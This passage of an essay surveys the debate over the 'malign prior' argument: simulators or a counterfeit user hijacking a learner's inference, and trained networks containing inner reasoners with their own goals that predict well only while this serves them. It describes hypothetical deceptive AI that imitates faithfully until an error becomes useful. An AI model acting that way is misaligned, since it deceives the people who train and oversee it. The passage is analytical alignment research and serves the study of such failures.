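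Control over the world is the easiest condition to meet. Software that places orders without a person checking each one has it, and a forecaster has it indirectly if people act on its forecasts. None of the systems above clearly meets all four conditions. A machine that did would combine the broad reasoning of a language model with the explicit value inference of an assistance game.

### What if training keeps only one hypothesis?

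The factory's learner averaged over two hypotheses, but Christiano thinks training a neural network is more like searching for the single most probable one. A factory run by such a network would act on one hypothesis rather than on odds of 8 to 1. If training produced the ordinary hypothesis, the network would make antibiotics and the muman would have no influence. If training produced the simulation hypothesis, the network would be certain of it and make cubes. Further messages from the user wouldn't move the network from one hypothesis to the other.

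Keeping only one hypothesis also weakens the limit on how often a learner can be wrong. Cohen explained why in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented his imitator. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024. A learner that averages over all its hypotheses can make at most about 10 bits of total error, but one that trusts only its leading hypothesis could be wrong about a thousand times if a thousand false hypotheses started with higher probabilities than the true one and each failed on a different occasion.

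Cohen considered this sequence of failures preposterous in the real world. If the first thing a learner saw was a paragraph of English, he would expect at least half of the models ahead of the true one to have predicted something else. Those models would all fail at once, and the learner would catch up quickly. He allowed that this rapid progress might eventually end, leaving only models that could predict correctly. The simulators would be among them, so his argument rules out models that predict badly but doesn't rule out a muman.

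Christiano argues more broadly that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, and that the simplest way for the network to predict well may be to contain a reasoner that uses a better prior. That reasoner might pursue its own goals and predict accurately only while doing so served them. A participant in the nostalgebraist discussion described hostile programs in the universal prior as one case of this general problem, in which a search for good solutions finds something that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

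A reasoner could exist inside a network without living in another universe or inventing a counterfeit user. Finding one would show that training can produce unwanted goals, but not whether the network gave any weight to hypotheses about simulators.

### Would a good reasoner believe the simulators?

Byrnes, who doubted that programmers could choose an AI's bridge rules, had also presented Kosoy with a dilemma. If studying metacosmology wouldn't lead her to obey simulators, he asked, why would it lead an AI to? If it would, he said, then on reflection she would be on the simulators' side.

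Byrnes asked the same about her theory of physicalist agents. He argued that if she could invent a way of reasoning that resists simulators, an AI should be able to invent it too, or read her post. He expected her to answer that an AI can't change its own prior. In that case, he said, designers could give it a prior like a human's, since hers seemed to protect her.

Kosoy had answered that simulators would target a powerful AI, not a milkmaid. So if a human isn't convinced that she is in a simulation, that is little evidence about what an AI would believe, even one with the same prior. Kosoy accepted that an AI might discover physicalism by itself, but wasn't sure this would make it safe.

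This answer explains why the AI and its user might disagree. It doesn't show that the AI would find the evidence for simulators convincing. Whether it would depends on what metacosmology would reveal. Byrnes also noted that people who do strange things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives than an argument, such as hearing a voice in their heads or wanting to fit in.

The dilemma also leaves out a difference between Kosoy and a value learner. If she became certain she was in a simulation, she would still know what she wanted, and she could believe the simulators' story without adopting their goals. A value learner can't separate beliefs from goals so easily, because it infers its goals from its beliefs about the world.

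The participant who thought that general reasoning could replace running programs made a more practical objection, that the argument applies only to designs in which people write a module to work out where the machine is and the machine acts blindly on the result. An AI that grew out of a language model trained by reinforcement learning, they argued, could disregard universes with hostile inhabitants, as people can, if it had a good decision theory. The participant added that simulators would bother only with targets who could cause large-scale consequences and were clever enough to realise that they might be in a simulation, but not clever enough to ignore blackmail. If few such targets exist, simulators may have no reason to try.

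That objection works against threats, but the muman makes none. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* was optimistic for a different reason, expecting the first superintelligent machines to be "fuzzy reasoners" that relied on common sense, as people do. The commenter thought these machines would commit to a formal prior only after examining problems like this one much more thoroughly than humans have. Common sense could protect a value learner if it included a firm idea of who the user was. A learner that was still uncertain about its user when it formalised its reasoning would have to settle the question with the beliefs it had.

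Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He notes that no robot could run Solomonoff's method, and that the argument may or may not apply to whatever approximation a robot used instead. He is also unsure whether the question matters for AI safety. He believes the obstacles he raises count against many other versions of the argument, so his guess is some evidence against Kosoy's broader claim.

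Christiano takes a position between the two. He told Kosoy that they probably both saw the problem as a pain point for current theory, and that it wasn't clear their remaining disagreement should affect what anyone did. He later wrote that priors in general were a huge theoretical obstacle and had a reasonable chance of causing trouble in practice. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, report that Christiano considers his argument possibly rather than likely correct for the advanced systems people will eventually build.

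### Does imitating a human avoid the problem?

Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced machine trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

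Christiano's simulators are a hard case for this argument because they imitate the human perfectly until an error becomes useful, so Cohen and Hutter answer him separately.

Cohen and Hutter's answer is essentially the direct search that Christiano's earlier critic proposed, which picks an "important and exploitable" world without any simulators. They claim that this hypothesis would be much simpler because it wouldn't have to explain why intelligent beings decided to broadcast somebody else's observations, despite the resources required, the risk of achieving nothing and having no way to check whether they had succeeded.

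This argument barely depends on whether the learner is an imitator. If the direct search is shorter, a value learner or a weather forecaster is as well protected as an imitator. If Christiano is right that a signal built to be found is easier to specify than an important decision, then no learner has this protection, including an imitator.

Cohen and Hutter add that if simulators were the simpler explanation, we should believe they are producing our observations too. They regard this as a reason to reject the argument. Matolcsi, however, accepts that he is probably in a simulation, and Kosoy denies that a human and an AI in the same world should reach the same conclusion.

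Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to expect real learners to be Cartesian in at least one respect. An agent that compares actions needs a model that takes each possible action as input and returns its consequences. The physics inside the model doesn't determine how actions enter the model or how observations come out, so the designer or the training process has to add these rules. They deny that the rules reflect a philosophical mistake that a better understanding of embedded agents would correct. But the rules give simulators no advantage if every hypothesis shares them, as in Kosoy's physicalist agent.

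Imitation offers its own protection against the muman, because an imitator copies what the person does without inferring why. It can still go wrong if simulators change its forecast of what the person will do. For the imitator that asks for help, Cohen and his colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the human acted throughout. The proof assumes that the imitator's hypotheses include a correct model of the human.

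*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* is optimistic about imitation but acknowledges a similar difficulty. The machine must keep acting as the person would in unfamiliar situations and over long periods, which the post calls "nontrivial". Designers would first have to solve "inner optimization problems", including the danger that a machine trained to imitate contains a reasoner with other goals. So the claim that a machine would imitate well assumes much of what a defence against simulators must show.

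### Has anyone tested it?

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that tested hostile hypotheses in a trained network or in a practical approximation to universal induction. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of forum posts, was last edited in February 2026 and lists ten, the newest being Wyeth's from April 2025.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies hypotheses that depend on the predictor's own forecasts. It counts a hypothesis as computable from those forecasts if a single program with access to them can compute the hypothesis's predictions after any history. Hypotheses in which simulators react to a learner's beliefs would be roughly of this kind. The definition might therefore help to formalise the dispute over whether simulators can understand a prior that they cannot compute, but it doesn't determine how much weight these hypotheses would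 have.

### How a muman differs from an ordinary impostor

Real people can also pose as a learner's user. A thief with the user's password might type orders at her keyboard, or a rival might forge an email from her. These impostors live in the same world as the user, and further observation can expose them.

Suppose the factory's learner receives a message asking for steel cubes and believes with probability 0.1 that a rival forged it. The learner phones the user. If she sent the message, she will confirm it with probability 0.99. If a rival forged it, the learner will hear a confirmation with probability only 0.05, perhaps because the rival has also taken over the phone line. A denial raises the probability of forgery to

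$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91,$$

while a confirmation lowers it to about 0.006. The same call can't expose a muman, because the muman answers the phone exactly as the user would.

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, someone claimed that no observation could change the probability of being in a simulation. Wyeth replied that the learner gains evidence as soon as the simulation predicts something different, such as a promised reward that never arrives. His reply applies to simulators who make false predictions, and even more strongly to human impostors, since a thief has limited money, can't control every sensor and may run into the real user.

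Some impostors might deceive the learner for years. If its designers had defined the user as whoever produces a certain pattern of input, a thief who reproduced the whole pattern would count as the user. But people outside the machine could still discover the theft, arrest the thief and correct the definition. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, they have no muman to discover, because the real user typed every message and the mistake exists only in the learner's beliefs.

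Companies can also count forged messages to estimate how common forgery is, but nobody can count simulators in other universes. An experiment in which a machine obeys a forged order would therefore show that it had misjudged evidence about its own world, but not how much weight it gave to simulators. Even a machine that caught every forgery might still believe in the muman.
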